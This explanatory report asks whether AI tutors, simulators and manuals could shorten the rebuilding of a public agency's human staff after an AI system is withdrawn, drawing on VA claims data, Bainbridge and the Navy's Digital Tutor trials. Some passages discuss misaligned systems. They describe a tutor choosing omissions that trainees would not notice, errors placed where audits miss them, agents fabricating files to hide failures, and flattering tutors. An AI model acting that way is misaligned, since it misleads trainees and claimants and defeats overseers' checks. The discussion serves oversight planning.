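# Whether AI tutors and simulators could shorten the rebuilding of a human public workforce

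## What a rebuild involves and what the training tools are

A rebuild restores a government agency's ability to do its work with human staff after artificial intelligence (AI) systems have been doing it. An agency faces a rebuild when it has handed most of its work to AI, its skilled staff have retired or found other jobs, and it then has to take some or all of the AI out of service. The replaced system is the AI system that the agency takes out of service.

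The new staff have to learn work that few people still do. Earlier officials learnt it slowly, much of it from colleagues. AI might speed this up, because it can now write manuals, invent practice cases and teach learners one to one. But a rebuild of this kind may rely on the same systems that the agency is trying to do without. The whole sequence is still hypothetical, so the discussion starts from an imagined agency combining parts of real ones.

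### A benefits office before, during and after AI

This section uses an imagined public office that decides claims for disability payments as its example. Such decisions are a large part of what governments do. US agencies decide more cases each year than all the federal courts combined (Magesh, Martin and colleagues 2026, *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*). The office is modelled mostly on the disability programme of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which paid over $195 billion to more than 6.9 million veterans and family members in fiscal year 2025. Those figures come from *VA Disability Benefits* (Thomas 2026), testimony by the chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit body of the US Congress.

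Before AI, a few hundred people run the office. When a claim arrives, a claims examiner gathers medical and employment records, orders a medical examination if the records leave gaps, and decides whether the condition qualifies, how severe it is and what date payments run from. The examiner then explains the decision in a letter, and the claimant can appeal. Thomas reports that VA examiners must understand numerous sections of statute and regulation and weigh places, dates and the conditions that the law presumes certain toxic exposures cause. The rules also change. In August 2010 VA began to presume that Agent Orange, a herbicide US forces had sprayed in Vietnam, caused certain diseases, and it then had to adjudicate 260,000 new and previously denied claims.

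VA expects generative AI, which produces text and other content, to be capable of taking in documents, classifying them and making a preliminary decision. Michigan's health and human services department already uses an AI tool that helps employees read food-aid cases line by line before the money goes out, according to News From The States' *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026). The imagined office gradually goes further. The AI drafts decisions and examiners approve them, at first one at a time and later in batches, until the AI issues nearly all of them unaided. The office stops filling vacancies, and the examiners who stay lose their skills through disuse because a machine has taken over the task, which is called deskilling.

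No evidence shows that a real benefits agency has reached that point. VA's acting deputy chief information officer, Robert Orifici, told a House subcommittee in July 2026 that a trained employee decides every disability claim, according to FedScoop's *VA’s AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress*. But there is pressure in that direction. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (Will, 2026) quotes Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager at the Department of Agriculture, as saying of human review that "we just don't have the resources anymore". Rojas would let AI agents run without a person only under tight privileges and continuous monitoring. Still, his argument started from a shortage of staff, not confidence in the software, and an office could come to depend on AI that way without anyone having chosen it.

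Then the office has to remove the AI while claims keep arriving. It still has its legal mandate, its budget and its archive of files, and it can advertise for recruits. But it may have no one who has decided a claim by hand in the last ten years. Much depends on whether it has a retained core, a small group of staff who kept doing the work themselves while AI did the rest.

### Three reasons for taking the system out of service

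Why the office withdraws the system matters to the training plan, because it settles what help the recruits can call on.

The office may find that the system is faulty, meaning it makes mistakes, or misaligned, meaning it pursues aims its operators did not intend. In either case it can still answer questions, but nobody should take the answers on trust. VA has had mild problems of the faulty kind with its existing automation. Its inspector general found legal or procedural problems in almost all of the automated decisions and letters under review, especially in the notices for death benefits. FedScoop reports that 8,000 decisions or letters had omitted favourable findings and incomplete evidence summaries. A recruit who learnt the job from those letters would learn to leave out the same findings. With ordinary faults, an auditor can sample the output, find the pattern and warn the trainees.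 Misalignment is worse because the errors may occur where they serve the system's own aims and where a sample is least likely to catch them.

A second possibility is that the office loses the supplier or the service, perhaps overnight, because the company fails, the contract ends in a quarrel, a foreign government blocks access, or an attack takes the servers down. Any tutor or simulator that ran on the supplier's servers then stops working. Manuals that the AI wrote earlier survive if the office kept its own copies. The system may have been sound, so the office has no special reason to distrust these manuals.

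Elected leaders may also decide that people should do the work, however well the machine does it. Tom Barrett, who chairs the House subcommittee that questioned VA, asked for rules under which AI and automation "always have a human deciding in that process". This kind of decision leaves the most help available for a rebuild, because the system still works and people trust it. The office can keep it running throughout training, let recruits decide claims alongside it, and compare the results. The office can also set its own timetable, which would be hard after a collapse or a scandal.

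The reasons can overlap. Leaders may call for humans to make decisions because they suspect the system has a fault, though nobody has proved it. A cautious office would then distrust the system's teaching too.

### What a skilled workforce consists of

Suppose a former soldier files a claim for a lung disease, and the unit's records from one deployment are missing. An experienced examiner uses four things to assess the claim.

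The first is written knowledge, which consists of the statute, the regulations, the table that turns a medical condition into a percentage, and the office's own instructions. In this case the written rules list the diseases that the law presumes to come from service in particular places. Someone has to keep these documents current.

Practised skill lets the examiner find the one relevant clinic note in four hundred pages, see that the medical report does not answer the question the doctor was asked, and write a letter that will stand up on appeal. People acquire this skill by doing the task many times and finding out where they went wrong.

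Examiners need judgement when the rules don't settle a claim. For example, if two letters from comrades and a photograph place a soldier at a base, the examiner must decide whether that is enough. An examiner who has seen thirty such claims, and how appeal judges ruled on them, has a sense of the answer that a newcomer lacks. Much judgement, like much practised skill, is tacit knowledge, which people use but cannot fully put into words.

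Finally, the examiner needs the authority and contacts to act. The examiner's signature binds the government because the office has given this person the power to decide. The examiner also knows which archivist can find the unit's log, and that archivist will answer the examiner's calls.

A workforce needs all of these to function. Recruits who have memorized the regulations still get stuck on a long case file, and even a brilliant examiner without signing authority can only recommend a decision.

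### The training tools

AI-written documentation includes manuals, worked examples, decision logs and explanations of past cases. The AI system being replaced can write these as it works or all at once before the office shuts it off, or a different AI can write them later from the archive. Documentation supplies written knowledge and can describe hard cases, but reading about difficult claims doesn't give staff practice in deciding them. Its value also depends on whether the stated reasons for a decision were the real ones. That is far from certain, because generative systems largely remain "black boxes", as Thomas puts it, whose outputs even their designers may not fully understand.

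A simulator is a device or program that lets trainees practise a job on artificial cases without real consequences. Pilots have used them for decades. The benefits office's simulator would present an invented claim file, perhaps with a claimant to question by telephone, take the trainee's decision, and then show a correct one. Simulators build practised skill and can also build some judgement, because designers can fit more rare cases into a month than the office would see in years. But a person or system must first determine the right answer to each rare case, and the simulator can only be as good as that person's or system's grasp of the work.

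An AI tutor is software that teaches one learner at a time and adapts to what the learner does. There are two sorts, and their differences matter for a rebuild.

An intelligent tutoring system is an AI tutor built by hand for one subject from expert knowledge. This was the usual kind of AI tutor before language models. Its builders write down the steps of a correct solution and the common mistakes. The program compares each of the learner's steps with these, gives a hint when the learner goes wrong, and picks the next exercise to suit the learner. An office could own such a tutor and run it on its own machines, but experts would have to build it while they are still available and revise it whenever the law changes.

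A language-model tutor runs on a general-purpose language model, an AI system that has learnt to produce text from a vast body of existing text. If it is given an amendment to the regulations, it can start teaching the new rule the day after the change, in whatever order the learner asks. However, no expert has written its answers in advance, so it can explain a rule wrongly and sound just as fluent as when it is correct. It may also run on the same model as the replaced system, or come from the same supplier.

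Both kinds of tutor help trainees absorb written knowledge, and they speed up the learning of practised skills by correcting errors while the trainee still remembers making them. They can also talk a trainee through unusual cases. Tutors, manuals and simulators cannot give a trainee the authority to sign decisions, which the office grants, or contacts, which come from working with people. Trainees usually move into the job through supervised practice, in which they do real work under a qualified person who can step in. They learn judgement, meet the archivist, and give the office grounds for trusting them with a signature. Supervised practice also needs qualified people, and an office without a retained core has none left.

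The terms "independent resource" and "effect size" also recur in these arguments. An independent resource is a training resource that people can use and check without the replaced system or anything that relies on it. A handbook that examiners wrote before the AI arrived qualifies. A handbook that the replaced system wrote can still be used after the system has gone, but it is independent only if the office can check it some other way, such as against old decisions that people made and courts upheld. Researchers usually report how well a way of teaching works as an effect size, which is the difference between two groups' average scores, measured in standard deviations (the usual spread of scores). If scores follow a bell curve, an effect size of 0.5 means that the average learner in the better group outscores about 69% of the other group.

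### Rehiring in the US government, 2025 and 2026

The closest current case to a rebuild is the US federal government's attempt to restore staff after its 2025 cuts. AI did not replace these workers, so the case is relevant only to how hard it is to rehire.

In 2025, 348,219 people left federal employment and 116,912 joined (DeSilver, 2026, *Federal workforce shrank 10% in Trump's first year back in office*). The losses followed presidential directives to shrink the workforce. GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026), which covers 22 large agencies, attributes 83% of the departures to retirement or resignation, many of them under a scheme that paid people to stay at home until they left. Formal layoffs made up about 2%. The General Services Administration (GSA), which looks after federal buildings and purchasing, shrank 36.8%, from 13,391 staff in December 2024 to 8,467 in January 2026.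 DeSilver puts the GSA's drop at 22.7%, using personnel records for December 2025.

By spring 2026 the federal government was hiring again. Postings on the main federal jobs site rose 23% in March over the month before, according to Bloomberg Law's *A Year After DOGE, Trump Administration Is Quietly Hiring Again*. In November GSA's procurement arm was aiming to hire 1,000 people, mostly at entry level (Robles 2026, *GSA procurement shop aims to hire 1,000 employees with an entry-level emphasis*). Agencies were turning to AI over the same period, including to build the skills of their existing staff (Newhouse 2026, *Agencies look to AI to improve hiring and build workforce skills*). The official inventory for 2025 lists 3,611 uses of AI across 56 agencies, more than double the year before. But FedTech's *The AI Use That's Producing Results for Federal Agencies* (2026) also reports that the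 IRS had lost 63 employees who worked on AI, so the cuts also removed people who could have built the tools.

The recovery has been uneven, and claims examiners are among the worst cases. About 2,600 of them have left VA since January 2025, and VA has hired 19, according to personnel data through August 2026 analyzed in *The Federal Government Has Hired One Food Inspector This Year* (Haddad, 2026). VA would normally hire about 1,000 between January and August. Some of the shortfall is due to deliberate hiring restrictions, but the figures cannot separate the posts VA chose to leave empty from those it could not fill.

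People the government did want to hire provide better evidence of the difficulty. The National Endowment for the Humanities, which had lost two-thirds of its staff, invited a former employee to interview in March 2026, and NOTUS reports that the employee turned the job down. Those who do return start again as probationary employees with few protections, according to the Miami Herald. Young people are also losing interest, which is a problem for the recruitment drive that Newhouse (2026) describes in *OPM’s federal hiring push runs up against young workers’ waning interest*. No tutor or simulator can fix these problems, because training starts only after someone accepts a job.

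Most of the federal agencies have an advantage over the imagined office because they kept most of their staff, and those people never stopped doing the work. A new examiner at VA, for example, can still sit beside someone who decides claims every day.

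## Three views on retraining people with AI

The imagined office may have no experienced examiner for recruits to learn from, so it has to ask whether AI could teach them. Work on training, automation and AI safety suggests three answers. The fast-retraining view is that AI can bring recruits up to standard much faster than the old staff reached it. The dependence view is that such training relies on the system the office is trying to remove. The preparation view is that AI can teach safely if the office has kept some people, records and tests separate from it beforehand.

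Hardly anyone has written about rebuilding a public agency after AI has run it, so the arguments for these views are reconstructions based on the work of named authors. Those authors were mostly writing about other subjects, and several of them support more than one view.

### AI can retrain people quickly

The fast-retraining argument has three premises:

1. Training takes years mainly because expert teachers are scarce and the most instructive cases are rare.
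2. AI can give every recruit a teacher, and can pack years of rare cases into weeks of practice.
3. A system that does the work can also explain how to do it.

It follows that recruits who learn from AI can become competent in a fraction of the time their predecessors took.

Much of the support for the claim about rare cases comes from the US Air Force. In the 1980s its researchers developed Sherlock, an intelligent tutoring system that taught technicians to find faults in the test equipment for F-15 fighters. *Success in Tutoring Electronic Troubleshooting* (Parker) describes a field test at two F-15 bases, where airmen spent an average of 20 hours on the tutor. In *Improving Skills of Technicians and Other Middle-Level Skilled Workers*, Lesgold (2017) equates 25 hours of practice on Sherlock with four years of experience on the job. Lesgold, whose group built five generations of such tutors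 for the Air Force and Intel, adds that the results were still strong six months later and that the tests included real tasks. The last Intel tutor cost only about $70,000 to develop. The US Navy's Digital Tutor later aimed for a similar speed-up in training computer technicians.

These numbers are impressive, but the Air Force wasn't rebuilding a workforce. It still had experienced technicians, who could say what a good diagnosis looked like.

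A more recent trial involved work closer to that of a benefits office. *Helping the Helpers*, from Digital Government Hub, covers a generative AI chatbot that guides caseworkers through programmes such as Medicaid and food aid. In a randomized trial and a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles, the chatbot improved caseworkers' accuracy by an average of 40%, with the largest gains in the most difficult client scenarios. It also made the job easier to learn by summarizing dense policy manuals in plain language. A new examiner with a tool like this might do useful work within days. But the caseworkers were using the chatbot when their accuracy was measured, so the 40% figure doesn't measure how much they had learnt.

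A position paper from Google DeepMind gives the fullest defence of the claim that a system can explain its own work. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) argue that language models should actively teach people what the models have learned. Interpretability researchers try to work out how AI models arrive at their outputs, usually by inspecting a model's internal parts. Kim and colleagues want to add conversation, much of it led by the model.

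Their proposal has three requirements. The model must offer help without waiting for the right question. It must keep going over many turns, so that the learner can object or ask again. It must also track what the learner knows and misunderstands, and use this to choose its explanations. Meanwhile, the learner comes to understand the model better. Kim and colleagues compare this to a teacher who wants to teach well and knows that success depends on what the student understands.

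Kim and colleagues borrow from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky the idea that people learn most from tasks slightly too hard to do alone but possible with guidance. An AI with an accurate model of the learner could keep finding such tasks. Their main example is chess, where earlier researchers had taught grandmasters concepts drawn from AlphaZero, a program that plays better than any human. They imagine a version that could also talk. It would detect that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play, set puzzles to match, and answer the player's questions.

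They also imagine newcomers questioning a model trained on the whole history of a software project, including its failures and the developers' discussions. The benefits office could easily do the same with its claims, appeals and internal memos. A recruit might then ask why examiners stopped accepting a certain kind of medical letter and get an answer that no employee remembers.

Kim and colleagues want models to teach people because models are improving faster than people's understanding of them. Teaching would help people learn what the models have discovered, "rather than see us fall increasingly far from understanding them". The fast-retraining view goes further and holds that people who can keep up with a system while it works should be able to take over when it stops.

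The paper doesn't give that step enough support. Kim and colleagues call their examples hypothetical, and they want people to understand models, not replace them. The chess research also started with grandmasters, while the office would start with beginners.

### The rebuild depends on what it replaces

The dependence argument is that an agency rebuilds its human workforce because it can't, or won't, keep relying on the AI system it is replacing, and training people with that system continues the reliance. The training is therefore least dependable when the agency most needs to rebuild. This argument is strong when the system has failed or is misaligned, but much weaker when the system is sound and the withdrawal is a political choice.

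The classic source for this view is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper by a psychologist at University College London. Bainbridge looked at industrial plants and aircraft flight decks, where designers had automated the routine work and left a human operator to watch the machine and take over in abnormal conditions. The irony is that automation can make the operator's job harder and the operator's skill more important.

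Bainbridge starts with manual skill. An experienced operator moves a plant to a new setting smoothly and with very few actions, while a beginner overcorrects and makes the output swing around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring an automatic process may be a beginner again. Yet operators usually take over because something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than normal operation.

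Knowledge fades in a similar way. People recall most easily what they use often, and they come to understand a process by acting on it and seeing the results. Bainbridge expected people who learnt the theory in a classroom, without practical exercises, to understand little of it and remember less. The automated plants of 1983 relied on monitoring staff who had once run them by hand, but later generations would not have those skills. Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because people rarely have to step in.

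The imagined office has reached that later generation, and its AI may have worked well for ten years. But an examiner has more time than a plant operator, who may have only minutes to act, and Bainbridge thought people could be impressive problem solvers when they weren't under time pressure. Lost knowledge therefore matters far more to a benefits office than lost reflexes.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, which carry out many steps of a task with little human direction. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" by wearing away the attention, judgement and skill that it needs. If they are right, the examiners who spent years approving the AI's decisions may be less useful as teachers than their job titles suggest.

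Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, lists six things that remain after an organisation withdraws an AI system. One is "capability debris", the loss of human judgement, expertise and decision-making capacity that came with adopting the AI. Frimpong argues that switching off a system doesn't restore the human capacity it displaced, though organisations often assume it will. Frimpong's test is whether staff could competently do the pre-AI task today without the system. The imagined office would fail this test, which an auditor could apply using training assessments and error rates from manual work.

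The idea is plausible, but Frimpong's two cases don't show it happening. One is a recruiting tool that Amazon dropped after the tool learnt to mark down women's applications. Frimpong acknowledges that no independent account shows how it affected recruiters' judgement. The other is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority used a self-learning algorithm to flag possible fraud between 2013 and 2019. Officials wrongly accused about 26,000 families, and the cabinet resigned in January 2021. The record of that case details the harm to families and the loss of public trust, but it doesn't show whether officials could still judge a claim unaided. Frimpong's evidence of lost skill comes from earlier automation research, including a study of an accounting firm.

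Lovett (2026) argues in *The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons* that an office may not be able to rely on hiring experts from elsewhere. Employers share a pool of experienced people who were trained 5 to 20 years ago. Each employer saves money by giving beginners' work to AI and plans to hire from the pool when it needs experts, but hiring only moves existing experts between employers. If employers began cutting junior jobs in 2023, Lovett expects the shortage of experienced workers to show only between 2030 and 2045. Lovett presents this as a prediction and says most professions still show no measurable disruption to hiring.

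### Five kinds of dependence

A training programme can depend on the replaced system in five ways, and fixing one may leave the others in place.

An AI tutor or simulator may work only while the AI system is running. This applies to a tutor on the supplier's servers and to a simulator that the office owns but that gets its correct answers from the system being replaced. Bainbridge described a similar problem in control rooms, where operators who were used to computer-generated displays could lose them in an emergency. One solution was to wire the main instruments directly to the plant and use software only for the finer detail. Dependence on a running system is the easiest kind to detect, because the office can switch the system off for a day and see which lessons still work.

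The system may hold the only record of how the office does its work. The statutes would survive a shutdown, but the office may never have written down how it weighs a comrade's letter against a missing unit log. Asking the system may not help, even if it cooperates. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that models don't know why they behave as they do, and compare them to native speakers who produce fluent sentences but struggle to teach the rules. The office's files may also mislead recruits, because the last ten years of decisions would mostly be the AI's. Frimpong uses the term "data debris" for records that still contain a withdrawn system's classifications.

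The system may judge who is competent. Kim and colleagues suggest testing learners by asking them to predict what the model would say about a new example. That is a reasonable test of whether someone understands the model, but as an exam for claims examiners, it would pass people who agree with the AI even where the AI is wrong. For cases where nobody can look up the model's answer, Kim and colleagues propose measuring performance on the real task, such as whether a chess player's rating goes up. The office could similarly count how many of a recruit's decisions survive appeal.

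Somebody also has to check that the test is sound. Lovett distinguishes surface validation, which finds bad formatting and obvious contradictions, from substantive validation, which finds errors in work that looks right. Surface checks are easy to learn while using AI, but substantive checks require deep knowledge of the subject, and an office without a retained core may have nobody with that knowledge. Its managers could confirm that an exam was tidy and consistent, but not that its answers were correct.

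The system's aims may shape what it teaches. Kim and colleagues admit that their method is less suitable for "high-stakes safety situations with potentially deceptive models", because a conversation could miss important things about how such a model behaves. They think inspecting the model's internals may be better in those situations. A misaligned tutor could mislead recruits without lying, by leaving out one type of claim or always giving its preferred reading of a rule first. Good tutoring depends on knowing in detail what each recruit doesn't know, and the tutor could use that knowledge to choose omissions the recruit wouldn't notice.

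Mitchell and colleagues raise a related worry about AI agents that can predict what a supervisor is unlikely to inspect. They cite research in which agents concealed failures, for example by fabricating files. They also describe how teaching could go wrong even if the AI has no hidden aim. People tend to prefer fluent, agreeable answers, even when such answers make them less sceptical. A tutor trained on its users' approval may therefore rarely tell a recruit that a decision was bad.

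Kim and colleagues suggest that researchers could question a model that might be deceptive while altering its internal workings, much as surgeons talk to patients during awake brain surgery. A deceptive model would then have to keep its explanations consistent with what the researchers could see inside it. This is still a research idea, and a benefits office would need outside specialists to try it.

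Finally, trainees may perform well only with the AI's help. This could be true of the Los Angeles caseworkers, whose accuracy rose while they had the chatbot. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) models how this problem develops. In its model, people gain expertise only by practising unassisted on work the tool cannot do. If the tool is usually right, deferring to it makes sense in each case. But over a career, a worker who always defers misses the practice needed to build expertise.

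The same work describes an experiment in which access to AI made people more willing to answer but much less accurate. They were right 27.5% of the time without AI and 9.2% with it, while their average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100. Rewarding accuracy improved the results with or without AI. The experimenters concluded that AI had changed people's willingness to use their own judgement but not their ability to do so. If that holds for trainees, an office could avoid much of the harm by having them decide each case before seeing the AI's answer.

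Bainbridge had already wondered whether a display that needs no thought might teach an operator little about the plant, since people remember information better when they have had to work out what it means. A very clear AI tutor could have the same drawback.

Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that whether AI help erodes skill is an open question. They point to reviews of 79 and 54 classroom studies in which calculators improved students' skills. But generative AI can also set up the problem, which a calculator leaves to the student. The most discussed field evidence of skill loss from AI is a single study of nineteen endoscopists, and critics dispute it.

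### An agency can prepare for dependence

The preparation view accepts most of what the dependence view says about the danger, but denies that it is unavoidable. Its argument can be put like this:

1. A rebuild depends on the replaced system when the agency has no other source of experienced people, records or tests.
2. An agency can maintain other sources while the system is still working.
3. An AI tutor that people can check against those sources is useful even if they don't fully trust it.

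So AI can safely shorten a rebuild if the agency has prepared.

Bainbridge suggested preserving skill by letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. At one automated plant Bainbridge knew of, managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do their underlying task without AI and rotate between assisted and unassisted work. Lovett would add a minimum period of independent work before beginners get AI help, and places where they can practise without it. In the benefits office, a few examiners might decide every twentieth claim from start to finish. These examiners would be the retained core and could later supervise recruits.

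Bainbridge says operators must practise on a simulator if they can't do hands-on work. A basic simulator is enough to teach how a process normally behaves. But no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody knows about, so Bainbridge would use it to teach general problem-solving strategies. In the office, staff might practise on claims that the regulations don't cover, with experienced examiners judging their reasoning.

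Frimpong proposes a checklist for withdrawing an AI system, in which the organisation archives the system's outputs and decision logs, checks whether its data has contaminated other files, and assesses gaps in staff training. Kim and colleagues propose that the model write a report after each teaching conversation, like the minutes of a meeting, for people to check and improve. An office that collected these reports during normal operation would build up a set of explanations that its examiners could compare with old human decisions.

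Tests can also stay outside the AI. Mitchell and colleagues suggest having people record their own decision before they see the AI's, and planting known errors in its output to see who catches them. Both methods would work for trainees. But the different preparations depend closely on each other, because someone has to know enough about claims to plant a convincing error.

All of this works best early. Kim and colleagues wrote in June 2025 that most advanced models did not consistently show severe, overt deception, and they called this period a "crucial window" for people to catch up. The office's own time is limited too, because it can check the AI's explanations of decisions only while it still has an experienced examiner who can tell whether they are any good.

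Preparation costs money and looks like waste while the AI is working well. Lovett compares a reserve of human expertise to insurance, because people see its value only when they need it, but notes that no market exists to share the cost. Rojas complains that the government no longer has the staff to review AI output, which suggests that a proposal to decide claims by hand would struggle to get funding. Frimpong adds that an organisation that keeps a thorough record of its AI's failures creates evidence against itself. Frimpong therefore expects such checklists to work only if regulators or large buyers insist on them and protect people who report problems honestly.

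Some employers do pay for future expertise. *The Capability Transfer* notes that IBM planned to triple its entry-level hiring in the United States in 2026, partly to secure a supply of senior staff. But IBM shifted those jobs from coding to working with customers, so its recruits may not gain experience in the work that AI has taken over.

The preparation view is less useful to an office that did none of this. Such an office has to choose between rebuilding slowly from old files and rebuilding faster with an AI teacher it can't fully check. Lovett leaves open whether AI mentoring could ever replace the junior jobs through which people have traditionally become experts.

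### Where the views part

Five questions divide the three views, and evidence can help with each of them.

1. How much faster do people learn with AI? If 25 hours really can replace four years, even an unprepared office might accept some risk to get the benefit. A small gain would make it hard to justify relying on a suspect teacher.
2. Does the skill survive without AI? The fast-retraining view needs recruits who can still decide claims after the tutor has gone. If they can't, the office has built a new dependence.
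3. How much of a rebuild is training? Recruits also need supervised practice, contacts and the authority to sign, and the office has to persuade them to take the job. If those steps take most of the time, a much better tutor will barely move the finishing date.
4. Can the office recover what the system knows? The answer decides how much an office loses if it kept no separate records, and whether it can make up for that after the system has failed.
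5. Can trainees catch a bad teacher? If beginners can spot bad lessons with a few simple checks, an office could use even a suspect system. If only experts can, it needs a retained core before it lets the AI teach.

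## How much faster people learn with tutoring software

A benefits office that has lost its examiners would save years if software could teach recruits at several times the usual speed. The best evidence that this is possible comes from the US Navy, where recruits who spent 16 weeks with a tutoring program repaired computer networks better than technicians with years of experience. Recent trials of AI tutors in schools and job training have produced much smaller gains. Much of the difference comes from who built the software and how long people used it.

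### The Navy's Digital Tutor

According to Navy News Service, the Navy began exploring tutoring software in 2007 with the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research. Fletcher and Morrison (2014), in *Accelerating Development of Expertise*, evaluated the project for the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a research centre that assessed it independently. They say DARPA reviewed technical training across the armed forces, listed 42 fields worth investing in, and chose the work of sailors who run ships' computer systems. About 2,000 recruits trained for this work each year, but technicians at sea still sent about 5,000 problems they couldn't solve to civilian experts ashore annually.

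The Navy gave recruits 16 weeks to qualify for the job. DARPA kept that limit but wanted recruits to finish as experts who could handle problems that normally require years of experience.

The Digital Tutor was an intelligent tutoring system that ran alongside a real Navy network. A sailor might have to find out why a group of users had lost their email. The sailor worked on the same software that ships used, and the program tracked each step. It inferred from those steps which approach the sailor was taking and what the sailor had misunderstood, then used this to choose the next problem or explanation. It also asked in a typed conversation why a step had worked or failed, and it rarely gave a direct hint or a correct answer. When it couldn't handle the conversation, it called a human mentor.

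Early problems took a few steps and a few minutes, while later ones were open-ended and took 30 to 40 minutes. Each topic had a fixed slot of about a week, so a sailor who mastered the topic early got harder problems instead of finishing sooner. Sailors typically spent six hours a day with the tutor, then two hours in a small study group with a Navy instructor.

After four weeks on the tutor, 20 students averaged 126 points on a knowledge test, while ten of the school's instructors averaged 96. Fletcher and Morrison still call the instructors essential for keeping order, helping when communication between a student and the program broke down, and teaching recruits how the Navy works. An expert often joined the last study group of the week to handle the hardest questions. This suggests that an office could run a course like this without every day-to-day instructor being a master of the work.

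### Sixteen weeks against nine years

In spring 2012, IDA compared 12 graduates of the 16-week tutor with 12 graduates of a 35-week course of lectures and laboratory work. It also tested 12 technicians with an average of 9.6 years' experience, whose commanders had picked them as especially capable.

For two and a half days, teams of three tried to repair faults taken from a database of 20,000 real requests for help. They had their notes and reference discs but not the tutor. Senior technicians scored each repair out of five points. The Digital Tutor teams solved 104 of the 140 problems they attempted, compared with 52 of 100 for the experienced teams and 33 of 87 for the classroom graduates. The tutor's graduates also made fewer harmful changes than the experienced technicians, 0.30 per problem attempted against 0.98.

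The tutor's graduates outscored the experienced group, with effect sizes of 4.19 in troubleshooting and 3.11 on the written knowledge test. Fletcher and Morrison class anything above 0.8 as very large. An effect size of 4.19 means that almost any tutor-trained team would be expected to beat almost any experienced team at troubleshooting.

The 4.19 figure calls for caution, though, because it compares only four teams with four others and measures the gap against the spread of team scores. Scores for teams of three usually vary less than scores for individuals, which makes the same advantage look bigger in standard deviations. When IDA tested sailors individually in 2010, after seven weeks on an unfinished version of the tutor, they beat graduates of a 19-week classroom course by 1.86 standard deviations. That is still a very large advantage, and probably a better guide to what one trainee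 might gain.

The choice of problems may also have lowered the experienced technicians' scores. The requests in the database concerned faults that technicians at sea had failed to fix, so the test gave extra weight to situations where their experience had not been enough. On the knowledge test, they were compared with people who had just spent months studying. Fletcher and Morrison acknowledge that this probably put the technicians at a disadvantage, particularly as those on large ships often specialise.

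The tutor's graduates did worse than the experienced teams in one exercise, which involved finding and fixing security problems such as viruses and compromised passwords. They scored 44.4% and the experienced teams 69.2%, an effect size of 0.97 in favour of the experienced teams, but with so few teams the difference was not statistically significant. When the groups had to build a working network from servers, cables and software, the tutor's graduates did better, by 0.33 standard deviations according to the report's detailed results and 0.74 according to its summary. Only two teams from each group took part, so neither figure is strong evidence.

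Senior technicians interviewed the tutor's graduates and technicians with nine years in the job, and scored them on each topic. A score of five meant that the candidate knew as much as the interviewers. After 16 weeks of tutoring, the graduates averaged 2.65, compared with 1.93 for the experienced technicians, but most of the graduates still knew much less than the Navy's best.

### The experts behind the software

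The project's organisers began by looking for human experts in each part of the job. They had each expert give a half-hour trial lesson, and chose 24 who were also good at teaching one person at a time. These tutors then taught a 16-week course to 15 sailors, mostly one to one, while the organisers recorded everything they said. About half the project's money went on finding the tutors and running this course. Some of the tutors then worked with software engineers to turn the recordings into lessons, which the team tested and revised piece by piece.

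In 2009, the 12 sailors who finished the human-taught course scored 2.09 standard deviations higher on a knowledge test than technicians with an average of 7.2 years' experience. Their teams also scored higher in troubleshooting, but the difference was not statistically significant. Fletcher and Morrison compared these sailors with later graduates of the software course on the parts of the knowledge test that both groups had taken. The software group scored slightly higher, but the difference could have been chance. Much of the speed-up therefore came from expert one-to-one teaching and a well-designed course. The software made it possible to give that teaching to far more people.

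The security module shows what happened when a good expert was missing. The Navy command that employed the chosen security tutor recalled them soon after the course began. The last-minute substitutes were capable technicians, but they knew less about security, were weaker tutors, and taught much of the material in lectures. The human-taught sailors lost the security exercise to the experienced technicians, as did graduates of the finished software nearly three years later. Fletcher and Morrison blame the lack of a suitable tutor. This is only one module and a handful of teams, but it is the closest the project came to testing tutoring software built without the right expert.

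The imagined benefits office could face the same problem in every subject, because the examiners who would fill the role of the 24 tutors have retired. The Digital Tutor's designers also interviewed the fleet's best technicians about the experiences and insights that had made them good, and people rarely write such things down in a case file. An office that had kept a core of examiners could record them teaching and build the course from that, while an office without one would be trying to build the whole course the way the Navy built its security module.

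Language models could make up for some of this. Burns (2026), in *What the research shows about generative AI in tutoring*, argues that generative AI makes it much cheaper to build a tutor for a new subject because nobody has to write every question and hint in advance. An office could use a language model to invent a thousand practice disability claims overnight, but it would still need someone who knew which claims were realistic, which taught something useful, and what a good examiner would do with them.

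The office also could not simply copy the Navy's software. Matuschak's *DARPA Digital Tutor* complains that the published descriptions are "too scant to build on" and that later papers mostly repeat the first one. It identifies the developer as Acuitus, a Californian company, and quotes a press report that the company's co-founder had received more than $50 million from US government agencies. The investment may well pay off. Fletcher and Morrison cite an estimate that bringing a sailor to the same standard through classroom training and seven years on the job would cost about 62% more. But they warn that the money must be spent up front, while the savings arrive slowly and often go to a different part of the organisation.

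### Sherlock and the Digital Tutor's later record

Sherlock, the Air Force's tutor, offers similar evidence. According to Fletcher and Morrison, 20 to 25 hours of practice with it improved technicians' performance on difficult and rare diagnostic tasks about as much as four years on the job. This supports the idea that concentrated practice on rare cases can save a great deal of time, but it doesn't show that 25 hours can teach everything else a technician learns in four years.

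The Navy also succeeded with a training system for sonar operators, who listen for other vessels. In a trial at sea, two days of training on a laptop version increased the area that a submarine could effectively search by a factor of 10.5. But Fletcher and Morrison say there are few such demonstrations. The three they describe are all military, and all involve interpreting technical systems to find something definite, such as a broken component or a submarine.

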